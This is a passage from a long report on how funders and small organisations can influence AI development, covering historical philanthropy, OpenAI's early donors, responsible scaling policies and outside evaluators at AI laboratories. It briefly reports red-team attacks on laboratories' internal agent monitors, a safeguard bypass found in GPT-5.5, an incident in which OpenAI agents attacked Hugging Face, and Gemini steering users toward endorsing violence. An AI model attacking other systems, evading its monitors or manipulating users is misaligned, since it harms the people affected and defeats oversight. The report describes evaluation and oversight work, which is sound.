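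Vaintrob replies that a tool can be worth building even if it is useful only between one generation of models and the next, because something important may happen in that time. This is true, but the funder would need luck or unusual foresight to pick the right few months. She also argues, more convincingly, that an early forecasting tool can produce data for later ones or speed up forecasting research, so some of its benefit remains after a better system replaces it.

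A new model may also improve a tool rather than replace it, if the builder can put the model inside the old software. A funder could ask applicants what would remain useful from their project if next year's model could do its central task unaided. A dataset, permission to handle confidential documents and a group of officials who know how to use the tool might all remain useful, but a long set of instructions that corrects one model's weaknesses probably wouldn't.

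### Who gets the computing power

As AI systems do more research, progress on an application will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. A small funder can't buy much computing power, so Forethought recommends persuading those who control it, such as laboratories and governments. For example, a laboratory might agree to devote 1% of its automated research to ways of checking that countries are keeping a treaty.

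*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (James Tillman, Forethought, November 2026) gives a reason to think such decisions are becoming more important. Early reasoning models seem to have gained nothing from using more computing power on a task than they had ever used on one in training. Tillman believes laboratories have begun to overcome this limit in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. If they succeed, it might make sense to use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power on one important task as the model used on a task in training.

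He expects this to work best where a system can recognise small steps forward, as in mathematics or hacking. Advice about a flood barrier gives no similar sign of progress, since the flood may not come for decades. Extra computing power may therefore help hackers before it helps ministries, unless somebody finds a good way to grade advice. A small group could afford to work on that, and a good grading method would give a laboratory's leaders a better reason to use computing power on such tools.

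### Tools that wait for users

Vaintrob pointed to how long institutions take to change when asked what people might regret in ten years. Her interviewer imagined a team that had spent all its time building a shiny AI adviser, and she added that no one would be using it. A builder can shorten the delay with a better interface, a trusted name or stronger privacy. For instance, if a ministry forbids staff to send documents to an outside company, the builder could offer a version that runs on the ministry's own computers.

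Delivering a tool six months early doesn't always mean people use it six months early. Suppose a ministry buys software once a year, in December. If the funded tool is ready in March and its rival in September, both wait until December and the head start makes no difference. If the funded tool is ready in November and the rival the following May, the ministry gets it a full year sooner. If delivery dates are random, the gain is zero half the time and twelve months the other half, so it still averages six months. A funder that knows the purchasing date can aim to deliver just before it, in which case even a three-week head start could bring the tool into use a year sooner.

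Forethought suggests getting some tools into use before they are very good, so that people become familiar with them and builders learn what goes wrong. Users may come to trust a mediocre tool, which then recommends itself over better ones. Forethought answers that some tool will have a first-mover advantage anyway, and that careful builders shouldn't leave it to others. This holds only if the careful builder's tool is better than the one it keeps out. Forethought also wants tools that outsiders can audit, and suggests that organisations with little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

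### Getting the safeguard in first

A short gain is most valuable when it brings a safeguard into use before the danger it guards against. Nobody knows either date, so a funder can only change the odds. Suppose a safeguard could arrive at any time from twelve months before the danger to twelve months after it, with each month equally likely. Each month gained then adds one in 24, or about 4 percentage points, to the chance that the safeguard comes first, and a six-month gain adds 25 points. If the $2 million grant has a 30% chance of achieving a six-month gain, it adds 7.5 points, while the same chance of a three-week gain adds less than 1.

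Small gains in time matter more in a closer race. If the two dates are certain to fall within two months of each other, the grant with the three-week gap adds about 5 points. Such close races are most likely when a single new model makes both the tool and the danger possible. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in and help defenders repair the flaws. Which comes first then depends on how soon each side can put the model to use. If the grant also brings the danger forward, only the difference between the two shifts counts.

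A safeguard may need to arrive well before the danger to be useful. Forethought notes that some applications need other systems built on top of them, which takes time. 80,000 Hours gives the example of tools for verifying agreements. If they arrived a few months sooner, governments or companies might settle important safety commitments before anyone developed dangerous AI systems. A tool that was ready only a week before those systems would leave too little time to negotiate an agreement.

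A funder can tell that a race is close only when both dates are near, and by then a grant that needs a year to produce a tool is too late. Preparation can shorten that year, because a team that already has the data, a working interface and the ministry's approval can add a suitable model as soon as one appears. But the funder would have to pay for this preparation before knowing whether the race will be close, and in many cases it wouldn't change the outcome, because the safeguard would have come first anyway or arrived far too late.

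## When philanthropy has steered a technology before

Forethought's case depends on guesses about success rates and delays. Donors have tried to speed up or redirect technologies before, and some of those attempts are documented. Three of the best-known successes are the contraceptive pill, molecular biology and the crop research behind the Green Revolution.

### The contraceptive pill

In the early 1950s the biologist Gregory Pincus worked at a small private laboratory in Worcester, Massachusetts. Margaret Sanger, who had campaigned for birth control since 1914, introduced him to Katharine McCormick, a biology graduate and the widow of an heir to a farm-machinery fortune. According to American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill*, McCormick kept asking Pincus how much he needed until he named a figure, $125,000, and she wrote him a cheque for $40,000. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth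 Control* reports that she later gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, and more than $2 million in all.

Hardly anyone besides Katharine McCormick would fund the birth control pill, because thirty American states still had laws restricting contraceptives and religious opposition kept government money away. PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* credits her with almost every dollar the pill required, but that leaves out the earlier work on hormone chemistry. Drug companies had spent years learning to make hormones cheaply, because doctors used them to treat menstrual disorders and prevent miscarriages. The price of progesterone, which stops ovulation during pregnancy, fell from $18 a gram in 1945 to 48 cents in 1952. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Syntex in Mexico City made a synthetic version in 1951 and Searle in Chicago made another in 1953. Both versions later went into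 birth control pills, and both companies sent Pincus samples when he asked.

The effect of McCormick's money depends partly on when she first gave it. American Heritage puts her first meeting with Pincus in early 1951, while PBS dates it to 8 June 1953. Pincus's colleague Min-Chueh Chang began testing progesterone on rabbits in April 1951, on a budget of a few thousand dollars. If PBS is right, Chang had already confirmed that progesterone stopped rabbits from ovulating, and Syntex had its hormone, before she paid anything. Her money would have gone mainly to tests in women, including the large field trials that began in Puerto Rico in April 1956.

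Companies were avoiding those steps. Even during the trials, Searle wasn't sure it wanted to sell a contraceptive, and its public relations staff warned that doing so could ruin the company's reputation. American regulators approved the pill in June 1960.

Writers divide the credit for the pill differently. The Population Reference Bureau gives it to Pincus's team. The medical historian Lara Marks, according to the Publishers Weekly review *Sexual Chemistry*, emphasises fears about population growth, new chemistry and the discovery of wild plants that yield hormones. Conscience's *The Battle for the Pill* (2015) describes a group effort in which Searle took a substantial risk. With so many contributors, somebody would probably have made a pill eventually, but McCormick may well have brought it forward by several years. A Harvard professor had proposed a daily hormone pill for birth control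 in 1945, and no company had taken up the idea when Pincus started.

She also pressed the researchers to go faster, and some of what they did would be unacceptable today. According to PBS, 50 infertility patients volunteered for an early trial, but the researchers gave the drug to another group of patients without their direct consent and tested it on 28 psychiatric patients. A 1966 British study found that women on the pill were about nine times as likely as other women to need hospital treatment for blood clots, although pregnancy was much more likely to cause a fatal clot.

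McCormick got the product she wanted, but she did not permanently change the industry's priorities. *The new contraceptive revolution* describes how the large drug companies later abandoned research on new contraceptives and progress stalled.

### Molecular biology

Warren Weaver, a mathematician, joined the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932 and soon led it into the field he later named molecular biology. He thought the tools of physics and chemistry could answer open questions about living things. From 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and his staff looked for researchers who crossed disciplines and persuaded them to work on biology. They mostly made small, targeted grants, which suited a foundation short of money during the Depression. The historian Lily Kay put the programme's spending in the United States at about $25 million between 1932 and 1959.

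When Warren Weaver was at the Rockefeller Foundation, Washington paid for agricultural research but little health research, and drug companies mainly financed their own laboratories, according to *Science Spawned by Foundations* from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University. Private foundations supported most academic science, and Rockefeller was the leading funder of basic biology. Weaver therefore had far more influence over his field than any small funder has over AI.

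Prizes are the usual evidence of success. According to *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people whom the foundation had supported, on average more than 19 years before they won. This doesn't prove that the foundation was good at spotting talent, because if it was funding most of the good laboratories in the field, most of the winners would have been its grantees even if it had picked among those laboratories at random. A fair test would compare its grantees with equally promising biologists it did not fund, and nobody seems to have done one.

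Historians disagree about how large the effect was and whether it was good. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* claims that the foundation established the field "almost singlehandedly". CSPO points to a dispute over whether Weaver gets too much credit, and whether his programme concentrated power unfairly and dropped promising lines of research. *Biopower* argues that Weaver wanted to apply the life sciences to social control. If the critics are right, the money did change the direction of biology, and some work that didn't fit Weaver's plan suffered.

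By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a much larger scale, and Weaver drew up the plan for the foundation to leave the field. According to CSPO, federal money had displaced the foundation's against Weaver's wishes. A funder that wants a field to grow should welcome richer backers, but once they arrive it can no longer choose what the field works on.

### The Green Revolution

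Weaver wanted the foundation to put more into agriculture. Since 1943 it had been running a crop programme in Mexico, where Norman Borlaug bred short, disease-resistant wheat. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, with about $7 million from Ford for buildings and equipment. Six years later the institute released IR8, which newspapers called "miracle rice".

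The new plants were bred to be short because fertiliser makes the heads of grain heavier, and tall plants then fall over. Short, stiff stems stay upright, so farmers can use much more fertiliser and harvest much more grain. Seed companies had little to gain from breeding such plants, because a farmer who buys wheat or rice seed once can replant part of each harvest. Governments supplied most of what the seeds needed to succeed, including irrigation, cheap fertiliser and guaranteed prices.

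Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, used the case at one of its events in 2017 to argue for taking risks. He credited the crop research with saving over a billion people from starvation, and said that if the funders had demanded proof in advance, the proof would have been wrong. Nobody can verify the billion, because it depends on what governments, grain traders and other breeders would have done without the research. Borlaug's wheat inherited its short stems from a Japanese variety that an American government breeder was already using, so others could have developed it too. Some historians also think that officials exaggerated the Indian famine of the mid-1960s, which would mean the seeds prevented fewer deaths.

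The new seeds increased harvests but also had side effects. Farmers with water, land and credit benefited first. Decades of pumping for wheat and rice have depleted the groundwater in the Indian state of Punjab. Fertiliser and pesticides have polluted rivers and wells in many regions. A few varieties replaced many local ones. The foundations had set out to increase food production, but they had little say over how people used the seeds once millions of farmers had them.

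### How far AI resembles these cases

In all three cases, companies had little interest in the donor's goal, a fairly cheap piece of work removed a major obstacle, and someone else could bring the result to many people.

Companies are very interested in AI, but they still neglect some uses of it, such as tools for ministries. People who build these tools can use the AI laboratories' models much as Pincus used Searle's hormones. But this neglect could end more quickly than drug companies' avoidance of contraceptives, which was due to laws and attitudes that took decades to change. A laboratory that ignores ministries because they spend too little could add a similar tool to its chatbot in an ordinary update.

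Cheap steps are easy to find in AI, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the obstacle. A breeder can weigh a harvest and doctors can count pregnancies, but advice to a ministry is much harder to grade. The most useful cheap step may therefore be to develop a reliable way to grade it.

The AI laboratories can reach the most users, since their chatbots already have hundreds of millions of them. Their position is a little like that of Searle, the company Pincus relied on, which had the sales network and also ended up with the patent. Chang later regretted that Pincus hadn't asked for a share of the patent for their own laboratory. Builders who depend on an AI laboratory for distribution should settle such terms early, while they still have something to bargain with.

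The biggest difference between these cases and AI is how long they took. By PBS's dating, the pill took seven years from McCormick's first cheque, and India's large wheat harvests came more than twenty years after the Mexican programme began. A team that started on an AI tool now and took seven years would finish in 2033, long after its first model was obsolete. These cases are better precedents for slow work, such as training people or changing how ministries make decisions, than for a product that has to beat the next model.

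### Grants to firms just above the cut-off

Famous cases can't show how often small grants work, but evidence from an American government programme comes closer. The Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms, and its officials rank the applicants in each competition. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared firms ranked just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it. These firms should be much alike, so if the winners do better later, the grant is probably the reason. The data cover competitions from 1995 to 2013 (Howell, 2019).

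Howell (2014) found in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* that an early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The grants also led to more patents and higher revenue, and they helped most when firms were short of cash. By the later years, each grant was about $150,000. With a nine-point increase, a funder would need to make about 11 grants of that size, spending $1.7 million, for each additional firm that raises venture capital.

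Bigger grants did much less. Firms that won an early grant could apply for a larger second one, but Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* that the second grant had no measurable effect except a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of the early winners never applied for it, and she found signs that these tended to be the stronger firms. On this evidence, a funder with $2 million might do better to give 13 small grants for prototypes than to give all the money to one team.

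The money seems to matter more than the prestige. Howell found that a government stamp of approval probably didn't explain the effect. Santoleri et al. tested this directly in a European programme and found that firms that received a "quality stamp" without money did no better afterwards. A small funder therefore can't expect its endorsement alone to help a builder much.

How a funder words its call for proposals matters too. Howell, Rathje and colleagues studied two kinds of grant competition that the US Air Force ran side by side. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, they report that awards that let firms suggest their own ideas led to more adoption of new technology than awards for tightly specified products. An AI funder could describe a problem, such as officials missing errors in briefings, and leave the design to the applicants.

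These studies are good evidence that small grants help small firms, but weaker evidence that grants change the direction of a technology, because some of the venture capital might otherwise have gone to similar firms. Investors can also change a firm's goals. A company that used a grant to build an augmentation tool might turn it into an agent once its new shareholders saw a larger market for agents.

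### What OpenAI's donors got

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donors pledged the $1 billion that Drago mentions but gave only about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Elon Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). OpenAI's mission was to build safe AI and spread the benefits widely, and its charter promised to avoid a race that left too little time for safety.

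In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, equal to about 22% of those donations. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains the reasons in unusual detail. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

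The grant to OpenAI was much larger than others in the field. Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support*, 2017). In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) suspected that OpenAI's real gain was the public approval of a funder known for caring about safety. Personal ties also complicated the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

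The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right, but the influence didn't last. In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company to raise money from investors. It spent $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and, by the Chronicle's account, more than $100 million on a later model. The 2017 grant would have covered the cost of training GPT-3 six times over, but less than a third of the cost of training the later model. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

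Early donations probably did affect AI, mainly by helping OpenAI recruit. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, offered ten leading researchers salaries far below what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. The effect of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant is harder to judge. Its defenders say that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have turned to investors sooner without the money, so the grant may even have delayed that move. Critics reply that the extra money let OpenAI run more experiments and so sped up AI development. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. People familiar with the grant have hinted at improvements they can't describe for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders can't check.

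So small sums can shift AI, at least when research is cheap, but OpenAI's donors couldn't control where it went afterwards. McCormick kept her influence because she could afford every step until Searle had a product to sell, whereas OpenAI's donors lost theirs when the next step cost more than they would give. The OpenAI Foundation did end up with a stake that was already worth more than the Gates Foundation's endowment in 2025, according to The New Indian Express. But a donor who wanted a safer or less hurried industry would not count that as success in itself.

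The Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI both kept their independence but gave up competing at the frontier. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen started the Allen Institute a year before OpenAI, with a similar mission and comparable funding. It remains a nonprofit and now concentrates on work that companies neglect, such as software for spotting illegal fishing. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as a reaction to OpenAI's secrecy over GPT-3, turned down a venture capitalist's promise to raise $100 million if it gave up its charitable status. With less than $3 million a year, it has stopped trying to build the largest open models.

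### The failures that nobody writes up

The pill and the Green Revolution appear again on a page inviting donors to work with Open Philanthropy. The funder has also paid historians to study past philanthropy, and its *History of Philanthropy* lists the results. Most of the titles are about successes, such as the campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States and the fall in the price of HIV drugs. Funders have good reasons to study success, but they can't learn from a collection like this how often similar grants fail.

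Suppose that 200 grants all went to neglected problems with a cheap next step and a ready route to users, and that five succeeded. Historians would write about the five, so a reader would find the same favourable conditions in every case and might conclude that they nearly guarantee success, even though only 2.5% of the grants succeeded.

Some philanthropic efforts failed, including one of McCormick's own. In 1927, long before she met Pincus, she set up a foundation to study whether hormones could explain her husband's schizophrenia. It worked in the same city as Pincus's later laboratory and had the same determined donor, but it never produced a treatment. This may be partly because nobody knew what the decisive step was. The work did bring her into contact with Hudson Hoagland, Pincus's scientific partner.

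The Rockefeller Foundation's later rice programme had mixed results. Between 1984 and 2000 it involved more than 700 scientists from about 30 countries, and it helped make rice the model plant for research on cereal genes. The Rockefeller Archive Center also credits the programme with "golden rice", a genetically modified variety containing vitamin A. Very few people have eaten this rice, although the Center writes that it offered better nutrition to millions. Farmers in the Philippines harvested the first large crop only in 2022, and a court there revoked the permit two years later.

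In 2006 the Rockefeller and Gates foundations formed an alliance to try to repeat the Green Revolution in Africa. An evaluation published in 2022 found that the alliance's latest programme had missed its main goal of raising the incomes and food security of nine million small farmers. This failure is particularly useful to study because the donors were experienced and had a famous success to copy.

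AI funders could make their record less selective at little cost. Howell could measure the effect of the energy grants only because officials had kept the rankings of the firms they turned down. A funder with more good applicants than money could also keep its rankings, write down what it expects from each project, and check on both the funded and the rejected applicants a few years later.

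## Ideas and prototypes that laboratories took over from small organisations

A small organisation can influence AI development without users of its own if a frontier laboratory adopts its ideas. The best-documented case is the responsible scaling policy, a set of published rules about which protections a laboratory needs before it trains or releases a more dangerous model. METR, the nonprofit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was one of its inventors. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding part of its policy, the promise to pause.

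### Degrees of adoption

A laboratory can adopt an idea to four degrees. It can cite the idea, which may change nothing. It can try it once, for instance by letting outsiders test a single model. It can make the idea routine, so that staff apply it to every new model and someone is held responsible if they don't. And it can keep the practice even when that means, for example, delaying a release, turning customers away or publishing an embarrassing finding. Many practices are never tested in this last way, such as a promise not to release dangerous models when all of a laboratory's models are harmless.

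Even a lasting practice may owe little to the organisation that claims credit for it. Four questions help to establish the cause:

- Who had the idea first, according to dated documents?
- Who carried it into the laboratory, and how much influence did they have there?
- What was the laboratory already doing or planning?
- What did rivals do if they had no contact with the organisation?

A rival independently adopting the same practice at about the same time is the best evidence that laboratories would have developed the idea anyway. But researchers at the frontier laboratories change jobs, share houses and read one another's papers, so hardly any laboratory is isolated from its rivals' ideas.

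### Where responsible scaling policies came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the group was called ARC Evals, asks developers to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous, how to test for them, what protections they require, whether to pause if those protections aren't ready, and how outsiders can check that the company keeps its commitments. One example is a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting that help, it shouldn't release the model, even to its own staff. If it couldn't stop thieves from copying the model, it should stop developing models with such abilities until its security improved.

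The idea does not seem to have come from Anthropic alone, although its policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared. METR wrote that it had already been consulting several parties, and it credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also recalls working with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea.

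Karnofsky was unusually well placed to pitch the idea to Anthropic because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He began advising the company about a year after it adopted the policy, joined full-time in January 2025 and led the 2026 rewrite. A small organisation without such connections is unlikely to get the same reception.

Anthropic might have written some kind of safety policy without METR. Its founders cared about safety, and several AI companies had already told the White House that they would test whether their models could copy themselves. It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic's policy influenced its rivals. Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's came out in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's in May 2024. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before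 its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

METR helped shape such policies early enough for governments to copy their form, though it probably didn't create the demand for them. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the companies' policies served as a foundation for those rules.

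### What changed inside Anthropic

Anthropic made the policy part of its routine, with some lapses. In October 2024, it admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

The policy's clearest effect was on misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These rely mainly on classifiers, which scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models this hard to misuse without the policy or something very similar. Many teams had to cooperate. Engineers had to run the classifiers efficiently on every relevant request, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless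 requests were blocked, and the partners that sell Claude on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. The policy gave all of them a common goal and put one officer in charge of it.

Karnofsky is not a neutral source, but he doesn't claim complete success. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth so much effort. He also thinks the policy may have led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures against model theft and neglect more ordinary security work. Staff disagreed about whether the new security standard required protection against theft by a skilled employee. In the same month that it turned on the protections, the company settled the question by amending a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

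### The promise to pause

METR's proposal always included an exception that let a developer continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". The second policy allowed one if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

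Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise altogether. Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies couldn't finish before more powerful models came out. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly, and the third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone. Semafor quotes an executive who said more bluntly that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

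The old policy had also given staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because the company might have to pause if they concluded that it had.

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal, but many people had thought it was. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended the policies in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression.

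| Part of the policy | Before version 3.0 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if protections aren't ready | Promised, with an escape clause | No promise, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a later level | Recommended to the whole industry |
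| Showing that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended, at a higher threshold |
| Overall risk assessment | Reports on particular models | A public report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Safety goals | Protections specified two levels ahead | A public list of goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding |

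The rewrite therefore kept the testing, the existing protections and the publication of risks. Version 3.2 also let Anthropic's independent trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the rewrite at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

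The laws preserve a similar part of the idea. They require developers to publish their frameworks, so Anthropic could not now drop the whole practice, but they let companies decide whether to promise to pause. METR warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and said it didn't intend its proposal as a substitute for regulation.

### From testing models to investigating laboratories

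Outside testing began before the scaling policies. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC Evals test whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and the models could not. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early access to its o3 model, and named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as groups it worked with.

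A test like this is much weaker than an audit. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that the group had never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Testing before release also comes too late if a company is already using a dangerous model internally. And testers may not see the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way round GPT-5.5's safeguards in just six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

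METR gradually gained more access. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared the unredacted text and a draft of its own internal review, and let METR interview key employees. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a wider pilot that spring, in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic.

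The July attack on Hugging Face led to a different kind of work, the investigation of an accident. METR published an outline on 28 July of how outsiders could do this, and within a month two of its staff and Redwood's chief scientist had done it at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers events from 26 June to 13 July. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as their report, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that the company still hadn't disclosed everything.

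METR's preparation mattered because OpenAI could call on people who already knew how to do the work. But OpenAI had a strong reason to invite an outside investigator after its agents had attacked another company. Without METR, it might have found a less qualified one, or taken longer.

### What happened to the promise to embed evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A voluntary accord that the White House presented later that month also encouraged outside auditors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

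Both companies have since made agreements, on quite different terms.

| Laboratory | Evaluator | Agreed work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff examine risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
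| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI | METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not announced in detail |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six-week check of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
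| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study of the inner workings of models in training | Goodfire plans to publish findings as it goes |

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

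OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and METR had proposed a much broader study. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

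OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers in October. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Independence is a problem at Anthropic too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to do similar work, although Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*.

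On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, bringing its total to five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in just over a year. Outside review is therefore becoming routine at Anthropic, while embedded review is still a trial at OpenAI. No embedded evaluator at either company has yet published a finding that ought to delay a valuable model.

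### Reasoning steps, model welfare and public input

Laboratories have adopted other ideas less widely. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the nonprofit Ought argued that developers should train AI systems on the steps of their reasoning as well as on their final answers. This method would suit advice that is hard to grade by its results, such as the flood-barrier paper, because an official can check the steps straight away. OpenAI tested the method on mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). People graded about 800,000 steps, and a model trained on those grades was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers.

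Ought deserves only some of the credit, because Google DeepMind had published a similar comparison in 2022 and both laboratories were already working on mathematical reasoning. The method also became less popular once an alternative that needed less computation worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that grading individual steps wasn't worth the extra computation, and it trained its R1 model mainly on whether the final answers were right.

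Model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, reached a laboratory more directly. In 2024 Eleos AI, a small nonprofit, helped to write *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. The paper urged companies to acknowledge the question, assess their models and prepare policies. Kyle Fish, who co-wrote it and had helped to found Eleos, joined Anthropic to work on the subject. The company announced a research programme in April 2025, had Eleos examine Claude Opus 4 before its release, and that August let some of its models end abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued publicly against treating AI systems as if they might be conscious, which suggests that competition wasn't pushing every company towards the idea. But Anthropic chose to hire Fish, so it was already interested, and it gives up very little by letting models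 end a few extreme conversations.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, completed one full trial with Anthropic. In 2023 they asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. The model did about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the published rules for its Claude 3 models. The public had influenced a commercial product, but Anthropic decided which of the public's suggestions to use.

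A small group can also get a laboratory to act by showing that its product fails. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The timing supports FAR.AI's claim that it caused these changes. But this account comes from a funder that was announcing a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI. Google may also have planned such work already, since Founders Pledge calls it the only major laboratory whose safety framework formally tracks manipulation.

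### Prototypes meant as precedents

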